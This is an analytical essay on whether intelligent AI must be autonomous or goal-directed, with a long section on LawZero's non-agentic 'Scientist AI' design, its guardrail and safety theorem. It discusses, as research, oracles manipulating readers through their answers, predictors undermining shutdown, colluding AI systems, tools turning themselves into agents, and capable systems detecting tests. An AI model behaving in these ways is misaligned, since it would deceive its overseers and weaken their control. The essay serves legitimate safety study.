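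Morari argues that even definitions of intelligence that don't mention goals depend on them. If intelligence means solving problems efficiently, one must ask which problems, and the answer will refer to somebody's goals. But those goals need not belong to the system. When a weather model predicts tomorrow's rain, the goal belongs to the farmer who wants to know whether to cut the hay. Morari also denies choosing a definition to suit his conclusion, because his opponents already think of intelligence as steering the future towards chosen outcomes. This reply works against those opponents, but not against anyone who defines intelligence by learning or inference.

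### The argument from delegation

A different argument starts from the reasons people use intelligent systems. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that driverless taxis could not serve the public efficiently if passengers had to specify every action on the way to their destination. The car must also avoid accidents in a fraction of a second, with no time to consult anyone. The general argument runs as follows:

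1. People use intelligent systems for tasks in which they cannot specify every step, or do not want to.
2. The system has to settle whatever steps they leave open.
3. A system that settles steps without a human specifying or approving them has some operational independence.
4. So any intelligent system has some operational independence when people use it.

Molina uses the term "abstraction gap" for the distance between a request and the actions that fulfil it. The gap is wide between "Take me to the airport" and the steering and braking that get a passenger there. It is much narrower for a thermostat set to 21 °C, which only has to compare two temperatures. The wider the gap, the more of the work the user delegates. The European Commission uses a version of this argument to explain what counts as an AI system under EU law.

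A chess program makes the gap measurable. Suppose a position has 32 legal moves and the user tells the program to play a good one. As far as the user can tell, each move is equally likely. Singling out one of 32 equally likely options takes five yes-or-no questions, because 2⁵ = 32, so the command leaves 5 bits of information unspecified. If the user asks for a knight move and there are four of them, the user has supplied 3 bits and 2 remain open. If the user names the exact move, no bits remain open. In a game where the program makes 40 moves, each from 32 equally likely options, the instruction "play well" leaves 200 bits to the program.

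These figures depend on who gives the command. A grandmaster might be sure that the program will choose one of two strong moves and think them equally likely, which leaves only 1 bit of uncertainty.

If the measure is taken to show how unpredictable a program is, a program that picks legal moves at random would have more autonomy than the best chess engine. The random program also scores 5 bits. A deterministic engine, which always plays the same move in the same position, scores 5 bits for the user but 0 for anyone who knows the program and has time to run it.

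Independence should therefore be measured against what people specified rather than what someone could in principle predict. The engine's programmers wrote the rules that produce the move, but neither they nor the user chose the move, and the programmers may be unable to find it without running the engine. By this measure, the engine and the random mover each determine 5 bits that no human specified, and learning the engine's code does not change that.

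The tie also shows that independence is not the same as intelligence. Suppose two of the 32 moves are good. The random mover will find one once in 16 attempts on average, while a strong engine will find one almost every time. The number of bits measures how much choice the user left open, and the engine's intelligence shows in how well it uses that choice.

Molina's definition of autonomy would not produce a tie, because it counts a system as autonomous with respect to a task only if the system can turn the request into successful actions without the user's help. The random mover usually fails to play a good move, so it lacks autonomy at that task. But this definition makes competence part of autonomy, so a link between intelligence and autonomy follows by definition. Molina lists autonomy with rational action, learning and the ability to explain results as properties that people associate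 with intelligent behaviour, but he does not treat it as a requirement for intelligence. He also observes that a system tends to seem more intelligent if it needs less help. This may partly explain why step 1 sounds obvious.

The delegation argument is sound, but it applies only to systems in use. A chess engine stored on a disk that nobody opens has the same ability as one in the middle of a game, but it makes no decisions. A system in use can also have very little independence. A chess engine might select one move from 32 and display it, leaving the user to decide whether to play it. Both cases are compatible with Feng and colleagues' view that designers choose how much autonomy to allow. Competitive pressure may lead companies to allow more, but the argument shows only that a system in use must have some.

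### The argument from internal choice

Even a system that may only answer "yes" or "no" has to work out its answer somehow. A chess program asked whether a certain move wins could examine the opponent's most obvious reply in depth, look briefly at ten replies, or answer at once. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of such choices called rational metareasoning, which treats what to compute next as a decision in its own right. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the theory to language models. It gives the examples of a driver who sees a sudden obstacle and has to react immediately, and someone choosing a retirement investment, who should think it over slowly.

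The central quantity is the value of computation, which is how much a computation is expected to improve the eventual decision, minus what is lost by doing it. If no available computation has a positive value, the reasoner should stop thinking and act.

For example, a chess player who is short of time believes that move A has a 60 per cent chance of winning and move B a 50 per cent chance. Studying B for another minute has a one-in-four chance of raising her estimate for B to 80 per cent and a three-in-four chance of lowering it to 40. She will play B in the first case and A in the second, so her expected chance of winning after studying is ¼ × 80 + ¾ × 60 = 65 per cent. Before counting the lost time, that is 5 percentage points better than playing A now. She should therefore study B if losing a minute on the clock lowers her chances by 2 points, but play A now if it lowers them by 7.

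One can build an argument for step 1 on this theory:

1. An intelligent system has limited time and computing power, so it cannot carry out every computation that might help.
2. It must therefore choose which computations to carry out and when to stop.
3. Choosing a computation is choosing an action.
4. A system that chooses its own actions has some autonomy.

*Learning to Select Computations* (2018) presents a method for making such choices. It calls the efficient use of limited computation an essential ingredient of intelligence, which supports the first step of this argument. It also reports that choosing computations optimally would take an impractical amount of computing. Real systems can therefore only approximate the optimal choice.

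Many systems do not choose how to use their limited computing power. A simple spam filter performs the same arithmetic on every message, and a chess program that always looks exactly six moves ahead follows a schedule its programmer fixed in advance. In both cases, a person made the choice. Premise 2 therefore holds for some intelligent systems and not for others, unless systems that follow a fixed schedule do not count as intelligent.

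Premise 3 is true only in a special sense of "action". *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes computations as internal actions, and distinguishes the information they provide from information that comes from outside. When the chess player studies move B, she changes her beliefs but not the board. Thinking does have side effects, since it takes time and energy, and a robot that stops to think in a doorway blocks the way. But the ability to choose one's thoughts is very different from the ability to choose what happens in the world, as with a prisoner in solitary confinement who can decide what to think about but can't open the door.

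The difference is less clear once a system has tools. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies metareasoning to agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. Such an agent has to decide whether to reason further, use a tool, gather evidence or check a result. The paper notes that not all of these are internal computations, because the agent may have to interact with its environment to observe it, and a tool that returns information may also operate the interface. A coding agent could find out what an unfamiliar program does by running it, and might delete a customer's files in the process. For this agent, unlike the chatbot without tools, deciding what to find out next can be an action in the ordinary sense.

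The argument from internal choice, when it succeeds, supports a stronger sense of autonomy than the argument from delegation. A system that weighs up which computation to do next is choosing its own steps towards a goal, while a random mover settles 5 bits without weighing up anything. But metareasoning needs a goal before it can begin, because a computation can only improve a decision by some standard of better and worse decisions. The designer can supply that standard entirely, and it may be as simple as giving an accurate answer quickly.

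### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block argued that intelligent behaviour does not guarantee real intelligence. His example, as Legg and Hutter recount it, is a machine that passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The machine does no reasoning and only looks up its replies in a huge table of questions and answers. It could never exist in practice, because the table would be too large. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10^80 possible strings of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a conversation can be much longer.

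Legg and Hutter accept that someone could raise the same objection against their formula. They reply that they do not care whether a system works by a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. By their definition, a suitable table would therefore be highly intelligent and would also count as an agent. Its answers would change with the conversation just as a goal-seeking speaker's would, but nothing in it would compare outcomes or look for a way to reach one. The argument from definition applies to the table only if behaving like something with goals is enough to make it goal-directed.

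Whether the lookup-table machine has autonomy in the sense of delegation depends on which human is meant. Someone who types a question does not specify the reply, and so leaves much for the machine to settle. But if people wrote the table, they chose every reply in advance, and the machine settles nothing they had not already settled. The chess engine is different, because its programmers never chose its individual moves. If a computer program filled in the table, that program made the choices people left open, and the machine only looks up the results.

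The table makes no internal choices, because it performs the same operation for every question. If it is intelligent, it is a counterexample to the argument from internal choice. A defender can reply that it is not intelligent, because it uses an impossibly large memory instead of making good use of limited computation. This view is reasonable and agrees with *Learning to Select Computations*. But the argument then depends on defining "intelligence" to include choosing computations efficiently, and anyone who rejects that definition can reject the conclusion.

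### From autonomy to intelligence

Some systems have independence and very little intelligence. Chai and Railton describe agency as a profile of seven capacities: representing the world, pursuing goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning, and exercising these capacities without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch can only give a fixed response to a stimulus. A sponge larva has slightly more capacity. It has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when the floor gets dusty is another low-level agent.

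Like the unattended washing machine, these systems are not evidence against step 1, but they show that a system acting on its own is weak evidence that it is intelligent. The philosopher Luciano Floridi goes further and describes AI as agency without intelligence. If he is right, step 1 is irrelevant to today's AI, because it applies only to things with some intelligence. Any risk from today's AI would have to come from its agency.

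Chai and Railton think agency is a core part of how a system becomes intelligent. They argue that agency and intelligence evolved together in nature, because an organism that acts can compare what happened with what it expected and learn from the difference. They see the same relationship in AlphaZero, whose developers found that it played better as they removed human input and left it to learn from games against itself.

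This is a claim about origins, and it allows exceptions. Chai and Railton note that people do not usually consider AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, or systems that recognise handwritten digits to be agents, because these systems only predict and classify. These systems learned without acting, from data that people had collected. Even when a system does learn by acting, its builders can stop the learning and use the result only to answer questions.

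Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a more exact connection between acting and knowing. They define a world model as a set of estimates that gives, for each situation and action, the probability of every possible next situation. Engineers have long disagreed about whether a capable agent needs one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without learning an explicit representation.

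The theorem concerns agents that can pursue many different goals on request. A goal may be a single state of the world or a sequence of sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger. The number of sub-goals, n, is the goal's depth. The failure rate, δ (delta), limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.2, for instance, its probability of achieving any goal up to depth n must be at least 80 per cent of the best possible agent's.

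Richens and colleagues show that an observer can work out a world model from such an agent's choices alone, by seeing how it responds to different goals. For example, a robot might throw balls at a basket and score 70 per cent of the time. An experimenter could let it choose between the goals of scoring at most r times in 100 throws and scoring more than r times. A competent robot will choose the second goal when r is 20 and the first when r is 90, switching when r reaches about 70. The experimenter can therefore discover the robot's success rate without asking it for an estimate, so the robot's way of choosing must already contain that information.

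If P is the true probability of some transition, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and an agent that always matches the best possible one, the error is at most 0.1 at a depth of 51 and 0.05 at a depth of 201. If the agent has only a quarter of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.75), the error is still at most 0.1 at a depth of 201. An agent that can handle long tasks therefore needs accurate knowledge, even if it often fails.

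Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on trained agents in a small simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The average error in the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences of goals.

The theorem covers only agents that succeed at a wide range of goals with several steps, so the light switch and the sponge larva are not counterexamples. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with what happens immediately after its next action can be optimal without having learned these probabilities. It has to know which action is most likely to produce the desired result, but not *how* likely that result is. An agent that acts at random, like the random mover in chess, needs no knowledge at all.

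Chai and Railton cite an older result, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem, for the principle that an effective regulator of a process needs a model of that process. This principle might also cover simpler systems, but Richens and colleagues object that the theorem proves only that a certain kind of regulator must respond to each situation in a fixed way. A device that did the same thing in every situation would satisfy that condition without containing any information about its surroundings.

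The proof of the 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the result also holds when the agent cannot. The proof shows that the agent's choices contain a world model, but it does not show that the agent uses one to plan.

The theorem shows that general, competent agents must have knowledge. The entailment claim requires the converse, but the theorem gives no reason to think that a system with knowledge must be an agent. Richens and colleagues explain that planning combines a world model with a goal to produce a way of acting. Without a goal, a world model does not favour any action over another.

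A world model can nevertheless make agency easier to add. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is enough to work out good behaviour for any well-defined objective, without further experience of the environment. Someone with such a model would need only a goal and a planning method to turn it into a capable agent. This is a reason to pay attention to what people connect to a knowledgeable system, although the knowledge alone does not supply a goal.

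*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) shows that AI developers already treat combining prediction with decision-making as optional. It describes a language model trained to simulate the environments in which AI agents work by predicting the state that follows an agent's action. Its developers studied both keeping this model separate from the agent, so that one system predicted and another decided, and combining the two functions in a single system.

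## Systems designed to be intelligent without pursuing goals

Several researchers have proposed systems that would understand a great deal without pursuing goals. If such a system worked, step 1 would be false under any definition of autonomy that requires goals.

### Oracles and tools

An oracle AI acts on the world only by answering questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded in a 2012 paper, *Thinking Inside the Box*, that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, partly because an oracle with goals could choose its answers to manipulate the people who read them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe work of this kind as an attempt to contain a superintelligence that already exists. Containment limits what a system can do but doesn't make it less goal-directed,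 so a contained oracle is not a counterexample to step 1.

In the same year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building "tool AI" instead of agents. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide whether to follow it. An agent with the same job would also carry out the plan. A tool of this kind still searches for the option that scores best by some standard, as a chess engine does when it only displays its move, but it has no means of acting on the result.

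The Scientist AI is a more ambitious design from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded. LawZero wants to train a predictor that is very unlikely to develop preferences, so that it would not need to be contained.

### Agency in three parts

The design follows from Bengio and colleagues' 2025 account of agency. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call an entity agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three of affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances increase from a weighing scale, which can only display a number, to a chess robot, which can move pieces, to a language model with internet access, which can send emails and run code. Their definition of intelligence covers learning, memory and inference, and does not mention goals.

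LawZero plans to raise intelligence while keeping affordances and goal-directedness low. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that removing any one of these three properties greatly reduces the risk. An intelligent system with goals cannot affect anything if it has no affordances, and one with vast affordances has no reason to use them for any particular purpose if it has no goals.

Defining the three separately does not show that engineers can build them separately. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical forum post, asserts that enough intelligence can lead to the other two "trivially". It does not argue for this directly, but gives an example in which someone asks the system how to cure cancer and receives a plan that includes building an agent. In this example, the system describes an agent, and people still have to decide whether to build it.

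In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) suggests measuring agency by how unlikely it would be to reach a goal by luck. He supposes that in Go only about one move in 100 is good enough against a reasonable opponent, and that a player needs about 100 such moves to win. A player who moved at random would then win with probability (1/100)^100, or 10^−200, which corresponds to about 664 bits. On this measure the random mover from the chess example has almost no agency because it does not reliably achieve anything, even though it settles 5 bits on every turn.

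### Turning text into evidence

Human writing is the obvious source of knowledge for such a system, but some of it is false. People also write to persuade, sell and entertain, so a model that learns to continue their sentences learns how they pursue their aims.

LawZero's remedy is to rewrite the training data before training begins, a step it calls contextualisation. Software leaves direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements unchanged, and rewrites every other claim as a record that a particular source said it at a particular time. For example, "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes a record that Ptolemy wrote this, which is true even though the claim itself is false.

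The system then has to explain why people wrote what they wrote, and it must always consider that they may have written it because it was true. Suppose many web pages say that a mineral water cures migraine. Before reading them, a careful reasoner might give the claim a 1 per cent chance. Suppose also that such pages would appear with probability 80 per cent if the water worked and, because the bottler pays for praise, 40 per cent if it did not. The probability that the water works is then 0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.4), or about 2 per cent, whereas a model that only imitated the pages would recommend the water.

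Bengio and colleagues state what contextualisation has to achieve but give no algorithm for it. Deciding which records to put in the plain form will take judgement, and putting a false one in that form would teach the system to treat it as fact.

### The estimator and the generator

The Scientist AI has two learned components. One, the estimator, takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with broad initial beliefs and updating them on all the data. The migraine calculation does this on a small scale. The posterior depends on the initial beliefs and the data, not on anyone's preferences about the answer.

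No computer could calculate this posterior exactly for everything people can say in a language, so the estimator approximates it using hypotheses from the generator. If someone asks whether a bridge will collapse in a flood, the generator might produce the hypothesis that the bridge's foundations rest on gravel. The estimator could give this hypothesis a 30 per cent chance of being true, and put the probability of collapse at 20 per cent if it is true and 1 per cent if it is not. The combined probability of collapse is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 1 = 6.7 per cent.

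Fornasiere and colleagues allow the generator to produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as a lawyer might, provided the estimator evaluates them impartially. This arrangement has a long history in the theory of proof, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can make good use of a powerful but untrusted prover. It also produces a record of stated reasons that people can inspect.

Ordinary software, known as the scaffold, connects these components to users. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the estimator to predict how likely a specified harm would be with and without the answer's release. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the probability of harm by more than a set amount. LawZero also hopes to use this check, the guardrail, to block dangerous actions by other companies' agents.

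### Consequence invariance

Contextualisation should keep the aims of human writers out of the estimator, but training could introduce new aims. If developers reward a model when its answers lead to results they like, they select for models whose answers produce those results. The Scientist AI's designers therefore exclude any training signal that depends on the effects of the model's predictions, a rule they call consequence invariance.

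Under this rule the estimator learns from a fixed dataset. Developers may penalise an estimate for departing from what the data support, but not for what happened after someone acted on it. This excludes standard reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, observes the result and receives a reward. It also excludes subtler feedback, such as choosing between saved versions of the network based on how their forecasts turned out after release. If a released forecast affects the world, developers may record this in the dataset for a later training run, but only as one more observation to explain.

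The estimator can still predict consequences, as the guardrail requires, without adjusting its estimates to influence them. Similarly, a meteorologist can predict how many people will cancel picnics because of her forecast without changing the forecast to affect their plans.

Bengio and colleagues also define the rule mathematically. They consider every way of relabelling future events that leaves the past unchanged and preserves all the initial probabilities, such as swapping heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin. A training process is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled version the same way at every update. They prove that no such relabelling changes the Bayesian posterior. They do not require every network produced during training to be unchanged by relabelling, because a network that starts with random settings will almost certainly favour some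 outcomes by accident.

In one of their examples, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects the odds. Up and down are mirror images, so an invariant predictor that pushes the number upwards at −5 must push it downwards equally hard at +5. The predictor therefore cannot steer the number to +10 from wherever it stands, because that would require pushing upwards at both points. It can still steer the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The amount of protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse.

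### The formal safety argument

If training succeeded completely, the estimator would match the posterior. The 2026 safety argument mainly concerns the imperfect predictors that training passes through on the way. Its authors first choose a harm, such as the system reducing people's ability to shut it down. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of that harm by more than a chosen limit. Their main theorem states that at every step of training

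P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

- P(dangerous) is the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor.
- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, among networks with random starting settings. Training error here means a score for how far a predictor is from the posterior.
- C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share at any level of error.

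The proof sorts all possible predictors into bands with similar training error. In every band, the share of dangerous predictors starts at R or less and training multiplies it by at most C, so neither the share in any band nor the average over all bands can exceed C × R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the limit would be 1, and the theorem would not be useful.

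The theorem is therefore only as reassuring as the values of C and R, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice. They expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require coordination. Suppose the estimator acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and seriously harming 100 users would take 100 wrong approvals per user. If each error had a probability of 1 in 100 and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 occurring would be 10^−20,000.

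This figure is an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that the errors are independent. Independence is doubtful for a neural network, because one bad generalisation, such as treating flattery as harmless, could produce thousands of wrong approvals at once. Similarly, according to the technical appendix, dangerous predictors might not be rare if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training error.

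The argument that C is small relies on consequence invariance. If training receives no signal from the effects of predictions, it does not directly favour dangerous predictors, and could favour them only through accidental correlations. This is a good reason to expect C to be much smaller than under reinforcement learning, but it does not provide an estimate of C.

The wider safety case also requires the initial beliefs and the data to be neutral, which rules out data selected to make an accurate predictor cause harm. The guardrail must be adequate even with a perfect estimator, because many individually acceptable answers could add up to a harmful result. A weaker result in the same paper does not assume that C is small. It shows that the guarded system approaches the safety of the guarded posterior as computing power increases, provided that the accuracy argument holds and the guardrail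 is adequate.

The paper supports these assumptions with informal arguments, not experiments. It proposes a test in which researchers would train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. Researchers also cannot simply sample a few thousand good predictors and count the dangerous ones, because networks with random settings almost never predict well. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the work, says that the argument rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. The argument also does not cover deliberate misuse or isolated honest mistakes.

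### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can alter the event it describes. Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing if the published forecast is low, but a 99 per cent chance if the forecast is high enough to make depositors withdraw their money. Forecasts of 5 and 99 per cent would both be accurate once published. If developers rewarded an estimator for accuracy after publication, training would favour the 99 per cent forecast, which makes the bank almost certain to fail, because that forecast has the lower expected squared error (0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, compared with 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475).

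LawZero's solution is to have the estimator predict, during training, how likely the event would be if the published forecast were q. The estimator does this for several values of q and receives no feedback from the real outcome. The scaffold then looks for a forecast that would remain accurate after publication. If there are several, it chooses by a rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm. If there are none, as when a warning of traffic jams clears the road, it chooses the forecast that differs least from the event's estimated probability after publication.

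This removes the incentive from training, but the designers still have to choose between 5 and 99 per cent when they write the rule, and their choice partly determines whether the bank survives. Fornasiere and colleagues also describe getting accurate answers to the conditional questions as an open problem.

Alternatively, under the 2025 proposal, the system could make predictions about an imagined world where it does not exist or has no influence. These predictions would be less accurate whenever people acted on them. A reader commenting on the summary that Bengio and colleagues published objected that conditional questions would also fail if AI systems colluded. The 2026 argument does not address this objection because it covers a single predictor and leaves groups of interacting predictors to future work.

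### Learning from people without imitating them

A language model can behave like an agent because it continues text that agents wrote. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* presents this as a dilemma, because a system is hard to train without human data, but a model trained on it can play a malicious character.

LawZero replies that contextualisation changes what the system learns to do. A language model predicts what somebody would write next, while the estimator judges whether a statement is true. The estimator can model a swindler in detail without swindling anyone, as a detective can. Users would ask their questions in the plain, factual form. Fornasiere and colleagues would also bar the public from asking how agents would behave, since the answer to "What would an expert chemist do in my position?" could be a recipe for a drug.

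This reply works only if the plain form, "X is true", keeps its ordinary meaning. Most records will be of someone making a claim, so the network might learn to treat "X is true" as "people say X". Bengio and colleagues expect otherwise, because one fact can explain thousands of reports more simply than a separate motive for each. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might prove hardest, he said that the meaning of statements whose truth nobody can observe directly might drift, and he proposed tests to detect this.

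The difficulty is related to the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally, called eliciting latent knowledge (the "ELK" in the talk's title). Bengio claims only a partial solution. The estimator might fail to reveal something it could deduce, but with enough data and computing power its confident answers should be trustworthy. The 2026 paper concedes that a network might also hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

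### Learning about causes without acting

The same forum post expresses doubt that a system could understand the world well without acting on it. For example, towns with more doctors may have more illness because doctors move to where people are ill. Statistics on towns cannot always show whether doctors cause the illness or illness attracts the doctors, but sending doctors to towns at random could. A commenter replies that text contains a good deal of causal information, because causes usually come before their effects and people are usually right when they describe causes. The poster answers that a system limited to such information would be an index of human knowledge, not a scientist.

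Text also includes reports of experiments, so the system would have access to what people learned by intervening. But when two theories fit the data equally well, it would average over them instead of seeking an experiment to decide between them. Bengio and colleagues say its predictions could help design experiments, which someone else would have to run.

The scaffold can also search databases or use other tools to improve an estimate. The system might still learn more slowly than one that was free to explore, and the essayist Gwern Branwen has argued that agents will outperform tools for reasons like this. This disadvantage may limit how intelligent a system without goals could become, or how many people would buy it. But step 1 is a claim about *any* intelligence, so even a modestly intelligent system without goals would refute it.

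### Building an agent around the predictor

Bengio told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that one can turn an honest predictor into an agent by asking it which actions would achieve a goal. Suppose a shopkeeper wants to clear old stock by Friday. A short program lists the options and queries the predictor for the probability that each will work. The predictor returns 30 per cent for a poster, 55 for a discount and 70 for both, so the program orders both, records the day's sales and queries the predictor again the next morning. The predictor has only estimated probabilities, but together with the program it pursues a goal.

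LawZero's researchers warned in 2025 that bad actors could turn the system into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal and feeding it the results of each action. The 2026 paper states that its guarantees do not stop anyone from using the predictor in an agentic system, and it does not cover the safety of such systems.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the design makes agency visible. The goal is written in the scaffold's code, where an auditor can read it, whereas a goal that a network picked up in training might remain hidden. The guardrail can also check each action before the program takes it. These are advantages, but a visible goal can still be a bad one. If lying about the stock gave an 80 per cent chance of clearing it, the shopkeeper's program would lie unless somebody had programmed it to count lying as a harm. The argument would also no longer apply if developers later trained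 the estimator on the results of the program's actions, because they would then be selecting it for its effects.

Somebody had to add the goal, which is the important point for the entailment claim. Richens and colleagues observe that a world model needs a goal and a planning method before it can act, and the same applies here. The goal is easy to add, which supports the choice reading of step 1.

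### The line between agents and non-agents

The reader who raised the problem of collusion also thinks that LawZero distinguishes too sharply between agents and other systems. On this view, a program trained to classify chess moves by quality differs from an agent only in that its outputs are labelled "classifications" instead of "moves". One can likewise describe any language model as just predicting the next word, so we learn little about a system from being able to describe it without mentioning goals.

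Another participant in the discussion replied that agency is a spectrum and that a system's place on it depends largely on how it is trained. At the high end would be a system that learns from a company's share price over several years while taking many actions every second. Language models that learn from rewards for completing tasks are several steps down. At the low end are systems, such as the Scientist AI, whose training depends only on their outputs and not on what those outputs cause. The participant accepted that there is no sharp line but argued that a dangerous agent is much less likely to emerge at the low end.

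One can also tell the chess classifier apart from an agent by changing how people use its answers. If the user always played the second-highest-rated move, a system trying to win would start rating the best move second. The classifier would give the same ratings as before, because they depend only on the quality of the moves. This test would be much harder to run on a very capable system, which might recognise it as a test.

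The critic adds that a powerful predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its world model could have the same effect as persistent goals. Several world models might fit the data equally well, leaving the system some freedom to choose among them. The Scientist AI is meant to estimate an average over such models, so a perfect estimator would have no such freedom. A real system would only approximate the average, and it would be hard to check that its approximations were not consistently biased in one direction.

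### What would remain of step 1

If the design worked, the estimator would produce probabilities, the generator would select hypotheses to examine, and the guardrail would withhold answers, all without a person specifying or approving each result. This is operational independence, so step 1 would still be true in that sense, as it is of a spam filter. The generator would even make the kind of internal choices that metareasoning describes, but it would make them by a standard its designers had set, which is whether a hypothesis improves the estimate.

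Step 1 would be false if "autonomy" meant goal-directedness, because the system would not favour any outcome in the world. Every real network has errors that lean one way or another, but these do not give it even the small degree of goal-directedness that the claim requires. A goal-directed system adjusts its behaviour to bring about the outcome it favours, whereas a weather model that slightly overstates the chance of rain does not adjust its forecasts to make more people carry umbrellas. To be goal-directed, a predictor would have to make errors that worked together across many different questions. Whether training would produce such a predictor depends on C and R, which nobody has measured.

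## Whether autonomy grows as systems become more capable

A predictor without goals would refute step 1 but not the tendency reading, on which autonomy usually rises with capability, because a tendency can have exceptions. For example, tall people tend to weigh more than short people, even though some tall people are thin.

Testing whether autonomy grows with capability requires choosing a definition of autonomy. A more capable model might be able to finish more work without help, or its users might let it do so more often. It might also pursue particular outcomes more persistently, whether or not anybody asked for them. Any of these could happen without the others.

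### The commercial case for agents

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that users will come to prefer agents to tools because people usually want a result, not advice on how to get it. Drivers, for example, follow directions only because the car can't drive itself. A tool also needs a person to carry out or approve its suggestions, and as the software improves, this person's part takes up a larger share of the total time. Gwern bases this point on Amdahl's law, the principle from computing that speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part takes.

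Suppose software takes 50 minutes to prepare a website repair and an engineer takes 10 minutes to approve it. Skipping the approval would cut the total time from 60 minutes to 50, or by one-sixth. If a better model prepares the repair in 5 minutes, skipping the approval would cut the total from 15 minutes to 5, or by two-thirds. The better model therefore gives the company a much stronger reason to skip the engineer's approval, even though she works as fast as before.

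Gwern's main illustration is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of engines. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the engine to check for blunders. Later players let the engine propose moves and chose among them. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly prepare openings for the engine to play.

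A bad move in chess loses only the game, though, and people often keep approvals because a mistake would do much more harm. Suppose the engineer's ten-minute check removes a one-in-500 chance that the repair takes the website down for a week. A week is about 10,000 minutes, so the check prevents 20 minutes of downtime on average. If a minute of downtime costs the company at least as much as a minute of delay, the check is worth making however fast the software becomes. The check loses its value if the engineer can no longer spot the error. Gwern thinks this is likely because people who supervise a capable system lose the skill to correct it.

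Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents. The argument predicts constant pressure towards more independence, but not how quickly people will give in to it. On this argument, systems gain independence only because people decide to stop checking, which supports the choice reading of step 1.

The forum post *Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool's advice could add to this pressure. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, that plan may be to turn the tool itself into an agent with that goal, since the tool is one of the available resources. One commenter objected that a tool told to do one finite thing and stop would have no reason to create an agent. The reply was that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. People would still have to decide whether to carry out the plan. Another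 commenter worried that people might make a tool more of an agent through small steps that each seemed sensible at the time.

### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern also argues that a system that can choose what to look at, what to compute and what to try next will learn more from the same resources than one that works through whatever its designers supply. This argument would hold even if no customer cared about independence.

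Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest of 1,024 oven settings at which a glue fails. If she chooses each setting after seeing the last result, she can test the middle of the remaining range each time and finish in 10 tests, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If a machine picks the settings at random, she will usually need hundreds of tests to find the exact boundary.

Gwern finds the same advantage at many levels of an AI system. A neural network can spend most of its computation on the relevant part of an image. A training program can select the examples that will teach a model most, and another program can search for a better network design. A finished system can look things up or run experiments. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool, because an agent can choose to be a tool and only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data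 to learn in which cases acting doesn't help. It also compares the best possible systems of each kind, so a developer with a limited budget might still get a more intelligent system by spending everything on prediction.

Much of this list consists of internal actions, like the chess player's decision to study move B, so a model could gain many of these advantages even if it could only answer questions. Looking things up and running experiments, however, require affordances.

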